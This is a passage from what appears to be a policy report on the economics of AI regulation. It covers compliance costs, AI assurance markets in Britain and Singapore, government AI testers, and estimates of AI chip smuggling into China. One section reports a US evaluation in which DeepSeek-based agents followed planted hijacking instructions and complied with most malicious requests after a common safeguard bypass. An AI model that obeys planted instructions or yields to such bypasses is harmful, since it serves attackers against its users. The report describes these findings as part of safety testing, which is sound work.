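| California's SB 53, strictest duties | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | When it is already a large company |

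The risk to competition therefore seems greater among small companies that make hiring or medical software than among developers trying to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic. For those developers, getting chips and researchers is much harder than compliance.

Thresholds also have problems. A developer might plan a training run of 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to stay just under the European limit, or divide its business to stay under a revenue limit. A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless someone raises it. Small companies can also make dangerous systems, so exempting companies with low revenue protects competition but means accepting that risk. This trade-off makes more sense for paperwork than for tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

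### Do audit duties protect incumbents?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. In AI, the argument is that leading developers will support compulsory audits because they already have the lawyers, logs and testing teams to pass them, while challengers would have to build these from scratch. Marthews and Tucker (2019) make a similar argument about privacy, seeing a possible trade-off between protecting consumers and promoting competition.

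There is little evidence on whether this has happened in AI. The cost figures weigh strongly against the concern where the law covers only very large training runs, because a leading developer gains little by imposing a cost of €1 million on a competitor that is spending €200 million. The developer also has to pay the cost itself, and an exemption for small firms would spare many of its challengers. Large companies have not consistently supported AI rules either, and some asked the EU to pause the AI Act in 2025.

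The capture argument is stronger when it concerns what an audit tests and who writes the criteria. Suppose a rule requires developers to monitor every conversation with their models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply, but one that publishes its model's weights cannot, however much it spends, because it never sees the conversations. A leading developer that helped to write such a rule could exclude competitors that release open models without raising anyone's costs by much. The rule might still be justified if open models were dangerous enough, but regulators should then defend it on those grounds and not treat it as a neutral audit requirement.

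Regulators can guard against this by specifying the result they want and accepting more than one way of showing it. They can also ask small developers and outside researchers to test the criteria before they become compulsory. A company's support for a rule is weak evidence either way, since a developer may want audits both because it fears accidents and because it expects to do well in the audits.

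### How rules could make entry easier

Some compliance tools could help small firms. The GDPR studies suggest that customers chose large vendors partly because they could not check small ones. A trusted audit would let them do so. An unknown developer could show a hospital the same certificate as Google, which might cost less than building a reputation over years. This would work only if customers trusted the certificate and did not treat it as a minimum requirement before choosing the best-known vendor.

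Governments can also pay part of the fixed cost once on behalf of all firms. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that, in Intellera's model, public testing facilities cut a small firm's costs by 24%, from €301,200 to €229,444. The remaining cost is still more than many start-ups could easily pay. Shared facilities make testing cheaper, but each company still has to write its own documentation and fix any problems found in testing.

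Free software has the same limit. Many of the audit tools researchers have collected cost nothing to download, but somebody has to choose one, learn it and interpret the results. Small firms may gain more from an official standard test with a clear pass mark, because it saves them from paying lawyers to work out what a vague duty means. The EU has been slow to provide such tests. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) says the delay made the original deadline unrealistic for many businesses. A large company can pay for legal advice while it waits and change its product later if the advice was wrong.

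The EU is also using regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. A 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, described in a Council of the EU document, included wider use of sandboxes and an EU-level sandbox from 2028. A start-up could use a sandbox to find out early whether its product complies. However, if places are few, sandboxes might mostly help companies that are good at applying.

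Nobody can yet test these arguments on the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the first duties start only in December 2027. Researchers could use the delay to prepare a comparison like the one for brokers. They could start recording revenue, compliance spending, closures and acquisitions now, both at companies that make hiring software, which the law covers, and at companies that make similar business software it doesn't cover. If small hiring-software companies closed or were sold more often than small companies in the other group once the duties began, the fixed-cost argument would have direct support in AI.

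### Concentration among auditors

Auditors and compliance vendors form a separate market, which can become concentrated even if the market for AI does not. In the GDPR data, for example, websites more than doubled their use of privacy-compliance vendors between May and the end of 2018, and the HHI among those vendors rose by 57%, from 3,825 to 5,985. Very few websites used any of these vendors, however, so a handful of popular products could have caused the change.

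AI auditing could go the same way. Very few auditors can examine a frontier model, and a single firm produced about a fifth of the audit reports collected under New York's hiring law. Under the EU's AI Act, a company needs government approval before it can carry out the outside assessments required for some high-risk systems. Singh, in *The Orphan Line Item*, says there are not yet enough approved bodies. A post on a personal blog is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the approval process began only in August 2025.

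Having few auditors would hurt small developers most. With little competition, auditors could charge more or make clients wait. The auditor BSI (2025) lists a rate of €545 an hour for extra work on certificates, so €200,000 would buy about 370 hours, or nine weeks of one person's time. A large company can sell its other products while it waits, but a start-up with one product may have no income until it gets its certificate.

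Frontier AI auditors have only a handful of possible clients, and the auditing market could be concentrated too. A developer would then have little choice of auditor, and its auditor could not afford to lose its business.

Accreditation could remove bad auditors, but it would also add a fixed cost for good ones. If every audit firm had to prove that it could examine hiring software, medical devices and frontier models, only the largest could afford to qualify. An accrediting body could instead approve firms for one kind of test at a time, so that a five-person team that is good at testing for bias could compete for that work.

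## Can a country gain an advantage by building AI testing and assurance capacity?

Few auditors can examine advanced AI, so a country that trained many of them might be able to sell their services to everyone else. Britain and Singapore are both trying this. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Rules, or cautious buyers, create demand for AI testing at home.
2. Local firms get that work first and learn from it.
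3. People trust tested AI more, so businesses and public services adopt it faster.
4. Other countries take up the local methods, and the firms that know them best win work abroad.

*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) argues that Britain can gain an advantage by building AI testing and assurance capacity. If every step worked, the country would gain market share and influence. Even Singapore, which has no frontier developer, could gain both.

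### Who has to buy the tests?

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expected most from compulsory rules. They wanted a three-year plan for mandatory standards where AI poses serious risks, arguing that these would create customers for testing firms, much as emissions standards drove investment in climate technology. Britain has instead tried to build up the supply of testing without a general law requiring anyone to buy it.

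Some of the demand for assurance comes from foreign law. The main official study of the market, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), cites evidence that British customers increasingly have the EU AI Act and New York's hiring law in mind when they look for assurance. These laws are unreliable sources of business, since the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems and New York has barely enforced its law. The White House Accord also creates demand, but at six American companies.

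Voluntary demand for AI assurance looks weak. DSIT surveyed 1,347 business leaders, and only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Many of these leaders did not know what AI assurance was or what it could do for them, so low confidence about compliance may not lead to demand for auditors. Most existing customers bought assurance to protect their reputation.

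Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, which summarises the economic analysis behind DSIT's study, lists four reasons why the market is smaller than it could be. One is that a company pays the full cost of a thorough audit but shares the benefit with everyone its AI might have harmed, so it buys less testing than would be best for society. DSIT estimates the gap between current sales and possible demand at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The amount of unmet demand is therefore very uncertain, since the top of that range is almost five times the bottom.

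The trade body techUK is more optimistic in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), which reports that investors now require evidence of assurance and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. The paper gives no figures, and techUK's members include companies that sell assurance.

The British state could also be a customer for testing firms. In August 2026 it opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy and test British AI (Salvador, 2026, *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme*). One competition is for security testing of AI agents. The other three cover health service productivity, computing infrastructure and defence, so testing firms will probably receive only part of the money.

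### What Britain counted

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes an industry of 524 firms that added £1.01 billion of value to the economy in 2024. Value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for supplies. Both figures come from DSIT's study, which breaks the firms down as follows.

| Type of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
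| Diversified firms that also sell assurance | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| Companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house | 33 | 6% |

Companies that build AI are the largest group. DSIT suggests this is because developers can see inside their own models and outsiders usually can't. It also found that members of the public would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. Specialised companies, which come closest to an independent auditing industry, contributed £0.36 billion, just over a third of the total.

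The government's roadmap also gives a figure of 161 firms and attributes it to the same November 2024 analysis, but DSIT's published study does not contain that number. Most likely, 161 is the number of assurance firms based in Britain, while 524 is the number of all firms that supply assurance there, including foreign ones. If so, fewer than a third of the suppliers are based in Britain.

DSIT says Britain's AI assurance market is larger, relative to the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France. That does not by itself show that Britain leads, because the market may be large partly because foreign firms do well in it.

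### What the £18.8 billion assumes

The two official projections for 2035 rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics extended the growth of the previous five years and projected £6.53 billion, even if many of the current obstacles remain. That requires growth of about 18% a year. The roadmap's figure is £18.8 billion, which requires about 30% a year for eleven years.

The higher figure holds only "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", so nearly two-thirds of the £18.8 billion depends on companies throughout the economy using much more AI. The government's argument is therefore somewhat circular, since it wants an assurance industry to speed up adoption and expects faster adoption to make the industry that large.

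For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* reports that Britain's entire AI sector had a value added of £11.8 billion in 2024. Its *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* puts the cyber security sector, with 2,603 firms, at about £9.1 billion. AI assurance would have to become twice as big as cyber security is now. That isn't impossible, since the AI sector doubled in a single year, but it is a hopeful scenario.

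The global forecasts are even less reliable. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways use an estimate from the investment firm Juniper Ventures that the world market will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which means more than doubling every year. The estimate also covers much more than testing, including research on making AI follow its developers' goals, secure hardware and identifiers for AI agents. If Britain took 8.5% of the 2030 market, matching its share of the world cyber security market in 2022, British firms would earn about £18 billion a year.

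The British and global estimates of today's market evidently measure different things, because Britain's £1.01 billion (about $1.3 billion) would be roughly four-fifths of the world market a year earlier. The forecast dates also get mixed up. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion by 2030, whereas the roadmap gives 2035. Reaching that size by 2030 would take growth of more than 60% a year.

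The government's own investment is small. Its AI Assurance Innovation Fund has £11 million, whereas Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had recommended £10 million in early grants plus £50 million in prizes and similar payments. In January 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, announced a Centre for AI Measurement. NPL called it a cornerstone of the fund and said it should give Britain "a distinct competitive advantage". The centre received £10.5 million from the government, according to *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026). If all of that came from the fund, only £500,000 remained for other recipients.

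### Can buyers tell good testing from bad?

The roadmap calls the quality of what British firms sell "currently unclear". Certificates for assurance skills exist, but buyers can't easily judge them, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. DSIT's earlier study described the same finding as covering tools that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" such measures, so the share that use them could be lower.

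A country that wants to export AI testing has a serious problem if buyers can't tell careful tests from superficial ones. Suppose a careful test of a hospital chatbot costs £50,000, a superficial one costs £10,000, and both end in a similar-looking certificate. Most hospitals will buy the cheaper test. The careful firm then has to lower its standards or close, and foreign buyers learn that a British certificate means little.

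The UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026. In its first year it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need, and map the information they need from clients. Certification comes later, so British buyers will not be able to hire certified auditors for some time.

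### Singapore's thirty tests

Singapore has put more of its effort into getting firms to run tests. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), introduced AI Verify in 2022. It combines process checks with software that tests conventional predictive models for fairness, robustness and whether people can explain their outputs. Project Moonshot followed in 2024 for applications built on language models. It runs standard sets of test questions and helps people attack an application with hostile prompts. Both tools are free and open-source.

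The Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs a company that uses generative AI with a specialist testing firm for up to three months. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the tests check for problems such as invented answers, leaks of private data, weak resistance to hostile prompts and a lack of human oversight. The two firms then publish a case study. The sandbox tests only the finished application, not the model underneath, and passing is not regulatory approval.

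A pilot in 2025 matched 17 companies with 16 testers. By May 2026 the programme, which the AI Verify Foundation runs with IMDA, had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 "geographies", according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. In the latest group of 13, Changi General Hospital had testers check a chatbot that junior doctors use to look up treatment guidelines. A Thai banking group's technology company had an internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two and Thai written in Roman letters.

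These are real products with real users, which is more than most audit tools can show, but there are very few of these products. If the 30 are the pilot's 17 plus the latest 13, as the totals suggest, the permanent sandbox completed about one or two tests a month in its first ten months.

The programme seems to help testing firms learn. In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit AI testers, and the AI Verify Foundation names six interested organisations. Five of them (AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, Resaro and Vulcan) had tested applications in the programme's latest group. The sixth is the accounting firm PwC. Firms could practise in the sandbox, publish what they did and then apply for accreditation. But the testers came from around the world, so Singapore is also training foreign competitors of its own firms.

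They are learning practical skills more than how to use a software package. The Straits Times reported that, after the pilot, the organisers said human experts were essential at every stage, from choosing the right tests to interpreting the results. This reliance on experts makes an early lead harder to copy, because a competitor can download Moonshot in minutes but still needs people with experience of testing systems such as medical chatbots. It also makes the industry harder to expand.

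### Have other countries adopted the methods?

Foreign companies have used Singapore's sandbox, but this does not mean that foreign governments have adopted its tests. In 2023 IMDA and the US standards agency NIST published a "crosswalk" showing which parts of AI Verify correspond to NIST's own framework for managing AI risk. A company can therefore reuse some of its paperwork, though neither side has to accept the other's results. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations drew heavily on Singapore's earlier governance framework for its voluntary 2024 guide to AI ethics. Singapore has thus influenced what neighbouring governments recommend, but there is no public sign that any of them require AI Verify's tests.

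Britain has a similar problem with the EU, its most important foreign market for compliance work. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a testing body outside the EU can carry out official assessments only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's conditions. Without an agreement, a British firm, however skilled, can help a client prepare but can't issue the assessment that some high-risk products need. Britain's advantage therefore depends on negotiating an agreement, and even then it would be following European criteria rather than exporting its own.

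### Does trust speed adoption?

British ministers often say that AI adoption depends on trust. In June 2026, the technology secretary called trust "absolutely critical to adoption" (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). In DSIT focus groups with 35 members of the public, participants judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. This suggests that a certificate might well increase trust, but the groups could not show whether hospitals or companies would then use more AI.

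People have adopted AI quickly in places where almost nobody tests it for local conditions. Dias reports in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* that India accounts for 16% of visits to ChatGPT and Brazil for 5.8%, the largest shares after the United States. Dias also points out that people in some countries already rely on AI too much, and good assurance should make them more careful. An honest tester will sometimes find that a product is not fit to use, which benefits patients or customers but lowers adoption.

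The claim is more believable for banks, drug companies and hospitals, where a mistake is expensive and buyers already expect outside checks. DSIT found that demand for assurance was most developed in such sectors. A government could test the effect cheaply by paying for assurance at a randomly chosen half of a group of similar hospitals and comparing how much each half used the same AI tools a year later. None of the British or Singaporean programmes appears to have done this.

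### Government testers and the software they share

Some governments have their own testing capacity. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI tests frontier models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities.

The UK AI Security Institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free, open-source program for testing AI models. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them (for example, as an agent with access to a computer) and a way to score the results. Inspect runs the tasks and records everything the model does. Another team can then run the same test on a different model, or check the first team's scoring. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect,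 including some in the United States.

Inspect is the best example of a local method spreading abroad. Evaluators chose it without any legal requirement, because it saved them from building the same thing themselves. Britain mostly gains influence, since its engineers decide what the program makes easy to measure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope Inspect will also help British firms, which could hire people trained on it and work with the team behind it. That advantage is likely to be small, because the software is free and a start-up in Toronto saves as much by using it as one in London.

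Access to models is a bigger weakness. AISI has no legal power to demand it, and almost all the models it most wants to test come from American companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim was to make sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, 2026).

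The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the White House had changed its mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Perhaps the Americans decided that British testing was useful to them, which would mean that AISI's skill had earned it some leverage. Either way, a foreign government had been able to stop the institute's most important work with a request.

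The EU has nearly the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but few evaluators. A country that wants influence over frontier developers needs both the skill to evaluate models and some way to make developers cooperate, such as a law they must follow to sell in a large market.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want AISI to broaden its work. They suggest that it help set requirements for "sovereign assurance" of critical infrastructure, meaning tests by domestic firms, and that UKAS certify the firms that qualify. They also want AISI to act as an honest broker between the AI superpowers. These roles could conflict, because other countries will be less willing to treat AISI as neutral if part of its job is to win contracts for British companies.

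### American tests of Chinese models

The United States has faced this problem more directly through its equivalent of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In September 2025 CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. When the testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones.

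Critics had grounds for saying that CAISI's evaluation served American industry as much as safety. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. CAISI tested for Chinese political bias but did not run a matching test for American bias.

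The security results may still be correct. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the hijacking tests, and a company choosing a model for its agents would want to know the results. The bias is more likely to be in the choice of what to test and how to announce it. A testing body can favour its own country while reporting only true results if it looks harder for faults in foreign products.

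A reader can partly correct for this by checking whether the body publishes its methods, runs the same tests on domestic models and publishes their bad results. Both countries have released much stronger models since 2025, so CAISI's figures are out of date. It is unknown whether DeepSeek lost any customers because of those figures. If government tests regularly favour domestic models, buyers elsewhere will give them less weight, and the testing country will lose the influence it wanted.

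### Do strict rules make firms more competitive?

In 1991, Michael Porter, a business economist at Harvard, proposed that environmental regulation can create an advantage. He developed the idea with Claas van der Linde in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They argued that pollution is often a sign of waste, and that a strict but flexible rule makes firms look for that waste. The resulting savings or better products may more than repay the cost of complying. Firms in the first country to adopt the rule also get a head start if other countries adopt it too.

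Economists distinguish a weak and a strong version of the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is that rules lead to innovation, and the strong version is that the innovation pays for the rules. Suppose a rule costs a factory £100,000 and prompts it to invent a process that saves £30,000. The weak version holds for this factory, but the strong version doesn't, because the factory is still £70,000 worse off.

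The reviews mostly support the weak version. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) found fairly clear evidence that environmental rules encourage innovation and mixed evidence on whether they make firms more competitive. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) concluded that strict rules did some harm to trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, especially in heavily polluting industries, though the effects were small compared with other influences. The rules also led to cleaner technology, but the benefits did not seem to cover the regulated firms' costs. In a meta-analysis of 103 studies, Cohen and Tubb (2018) found that the most common result was no significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole regions or countries than of firms or industries.

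This evidence offers some reassurance to governments worried that audits will ruin their AI developers, since environmental rules usually did little damage. It gives much less support to the hope that audits will give those developers an advantage. Small American brokers fit the same pattern, since their new compliance systems brought real improvements that did not cover the cost.

The comparison is also imperfect because a factory that wastes less solvent saves money straight away, while an AI developer that finds a bias in its hiring software may save nothing unless customers or courts would have noticed it.

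Testing firms stand to gain more directly, as makers of pollution filters did. If British companies spend an extra £1 billion on British auditors, the assurance industry's revenue rises by £1 billion, but so do those companies' costs. The country is better off only if the audits prevent enough harm or speed up enough useful adoption to outweigh the costs, or if the auditors later sell their services abroad. The official projections measure the size of the industry, so they don't show whether the country benefits.

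### What Chinese police contracts did for AI firms

There is direct evidence that government demand can help local AI firms, though it comes from facial recognition rather than testing and assurance. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese companies that won contracts with public security agencies. Such contracts bring money and prestige, but some also let the company train its software on large amounts of surveillance video. To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers compared contracts from agencies with many cameras to contracts from agencies with few.

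Companies that won the data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than those with data-poor contracts. They could reuse what they learned from police video in products for shops or banks. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a second study, found that firms with such contracts also became more likely to export. So in this industry, the state bought first, local firms learned, and some then sold abroad, much as advocates of assurance hope will happen in their field.

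The mechanism applies only partly to AI testing. The extra benefit came from the data, so a government that only pays for tests should expect a smaller benefit. To get a similar effect, Britain would have to let testing firms keep and reuse something valuable from public contracts, such as records of how AI agents fail in hospitals. Those records may contain patients' details or a developer's secrets. Unlike surveillance video, they also lose some of their value as they spread, because a developer that has seen the test questions can train its model to pass.

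The studies measured software development and exports, and did not show that the purchases benefited the people under surveillance. *AI-tocracy* found that local agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest and that this helped suppress later protests. A state seeking the same industrial gains would presumably not want to suppress protests.

### Countries that import their tests

Most countries can't realistically compete to lead in AI assurance, and many lack the means to check the AI that their own people use. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and many said access to computing power was a major obstacle. About 75% of the world's clusters of AI chips are in the United States and 15% in China, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI. Even using a closed model through its developer's service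 can cost thousands of dollars for one large test. Skilled staff are scarce too, and developing countries have little say in the international bodies that shape AI standards.

A country without its own testers can use foreign tests, but these may miss faults that matter there. One widely used test of social bias covers race, religion, disability and several other characteristics but not caste, so a model could pass it and still discriminate against millions of Indians.

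Fixing this takes much more than translation. Indian researchers went through the original questions by hand, removed or rewrote those that made no sense locally and added new ones. Human annotators checked the results. The team then machine-translated the questions into seven languages, had people verify the translations and developed new ways of scoring the answers, all before running any experiments. India has 22 official languages and more than 120 in total.

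This kind of local knowledge gives testers in developing countries an advantage at home that a London or Singapore firm can't easily match, but tests built on it are harder to export. A test for caste bias has few buyers in Brazil, while an English-language test of coding ability can be sold worldwide, so the richest testing firms have little commercial reason to develop local tests.

Dias recommends that developing countries pool resources and concentrate on the uses of AI that matter most to them. A shared regional laboratory could rent computing power and negotiate with developers on behalf of several governments. It could use free tools such as Inspect and Moonshot and spend its money on writing local test questions and paying people to judge the answers. Some governments may still hesitate to publish a bad result for fear of diplomatic backlash, a concern that also came up in the interviews.

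## Does better enforcement of chip export controls change who leads in AI?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to try to protect its lead in AI capability. The case for better enforcement rests on three claims: tools such as location checks reduce smuggling, less smuggling leaves Chinese developers with less compute, and less compute leaves their models further behind.

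American developers already have the best models, so enforcement is more likely to change the size of their lead than who leads. The best Chinese models are some months behind. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had come out a little over four months earlier, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). In late November 2026 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months. Chinese models would still count as frontier AI under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which allows a gap of up to a year. These comparisons leave out models that developers have not released.

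### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, or roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. Researchers convert other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so one newer B200 counts as more than two.

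Epoch AI studied chip smuggling from both the suppliers' and the buyers' sides. On the suppliers' side, it compiled court cases and news reports of missing or diverted chips totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling.

The last adjustment, for smuggling that goes unnoticed, matters most. As a simplified example, suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived. The true total would be 600,000 if investigators notice a quarter of all smuggling, about 190,000 if they notice 80%, and 1.5 million if they notice 10%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. Its middle value of 25% comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chips.

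For its buyer-side estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the supplier-side estimate, and Epoch AI combined the two.

An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025) covered 2024 alone.

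| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the Chinese market, so the agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

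Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest American prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is much less than 660,000, but it covers only one route. The difference might also have an innocent explanation, such as servers passing through a third port.

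### Two cases supply most of the evidence

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith (2026) said in *AI and the American Dream*, his Senate testimony in favour of tighter controls, that it would be the largest export-control case in American history.

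In October, Super Micro contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

The $2.5 billion is the value of servers that allegedly went to an intermediary. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that most of these servers ended up in China, but it gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth arrived there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion reached China.

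The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

Super Micro and Megaspeed together account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, or 89%. If prosecutors and journalists are wrong about these two companies, most of the direct evidence for large-scale smuggling is invalid. Epoch AI attributes only one quantity in the list, 1,776 chips, to a plea deal.

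There is much less doubt that smuggling happens. A participant has admitted to it, and CSET calls the diversion of chips to China "indisputable". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer, but his company earned the same from a chip wherever it ended up.

### Would better tools reduce smuggling?

Nobody has measured whether location checks reduce smuggling, but the two large cases suggest they might. In both, tens of thousands of chips were allegedly not where the buyer was supposed to keep them, and regular location checks could have revealed that quickly.

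One-off inspections may not be enough. A broker calling himself William described a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Smuggling is also profitable enough to continue despite some seizures. Chips sell in China for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who pays $100 and charges $150 breaks even if the authorities seize a third of the shipments. At a price of $200, they would have to seize half. Other costs and the risk of prison lower these break-even rates, but scarcer chips would sell for higher prices, which would raise them.

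Location checks usually detect that a chip is missing only after it has left, when the smuggler may already have been paid. The checks reduce smuggling only if the government uses them to prosecute smugglers or cut off the companies that supply them.

The American enforcement record is mixed. BIS, the agency that enforces the controls, stopped Super Micro's shipments to the intermediary long before prosecutors announced the case. But Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) says BIS is chronically understaffed and mostly punishes violations after the fact. Feith said in June 2026 that additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, were on course to be the fewest in a decade.

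### What halving smuggling would do to China's compute

Suppose enforcement nevertheless cut smuggling in half. Epoch AI says the 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling allegations equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million, and the total with smuggled chips at roughly 1.5 million.

| Estimate of smuggling | Smuggled | Total in China | Smuggled share | Fall in total if smuggling had been half as large |
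|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.29 million | 1.49 million | 19% | 10% |
| Central | 0.66 million | 1.86 million | 35% | 18% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 29% |

These totals leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk included them and estimated the supply at 2.7 million H100-equivalents. It reports that a colleague who instead estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies need got 2.8 million, but admitted to a good deal of guessing. The central estimate of smuggled chips is 24% of the 2.7 million, so halving the number smuggled would remove 12% of the total.

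New checks also can't remove chips that are already in China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025. If new checks had halved smuggling in that year alone, China would have ended the year with 13% fewer H100-equivalents, a difference of 240,000.

These cuts can be expressed as a delay. Epoch AI found that new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If China's stock grew at the same rate, a cut from 1.86 million to 1.53 million would set it back by 9 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.86 ÷ 1.53), or about two and a half months. The low and high estimates give delays of about one month and four months. If China's stock took 18 months to double, each delay would be twice as long.

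If enforcement removed the same share of China's compute each year, China would stay about two and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been.

### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese developer that cannot buy smuggled chips may be able to rent chips in another country. The 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, but its main conclusion is that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real number. Even the low end is slightly above Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, so a crackdown on smuggling alone could leave the larger source of chips unaffected.

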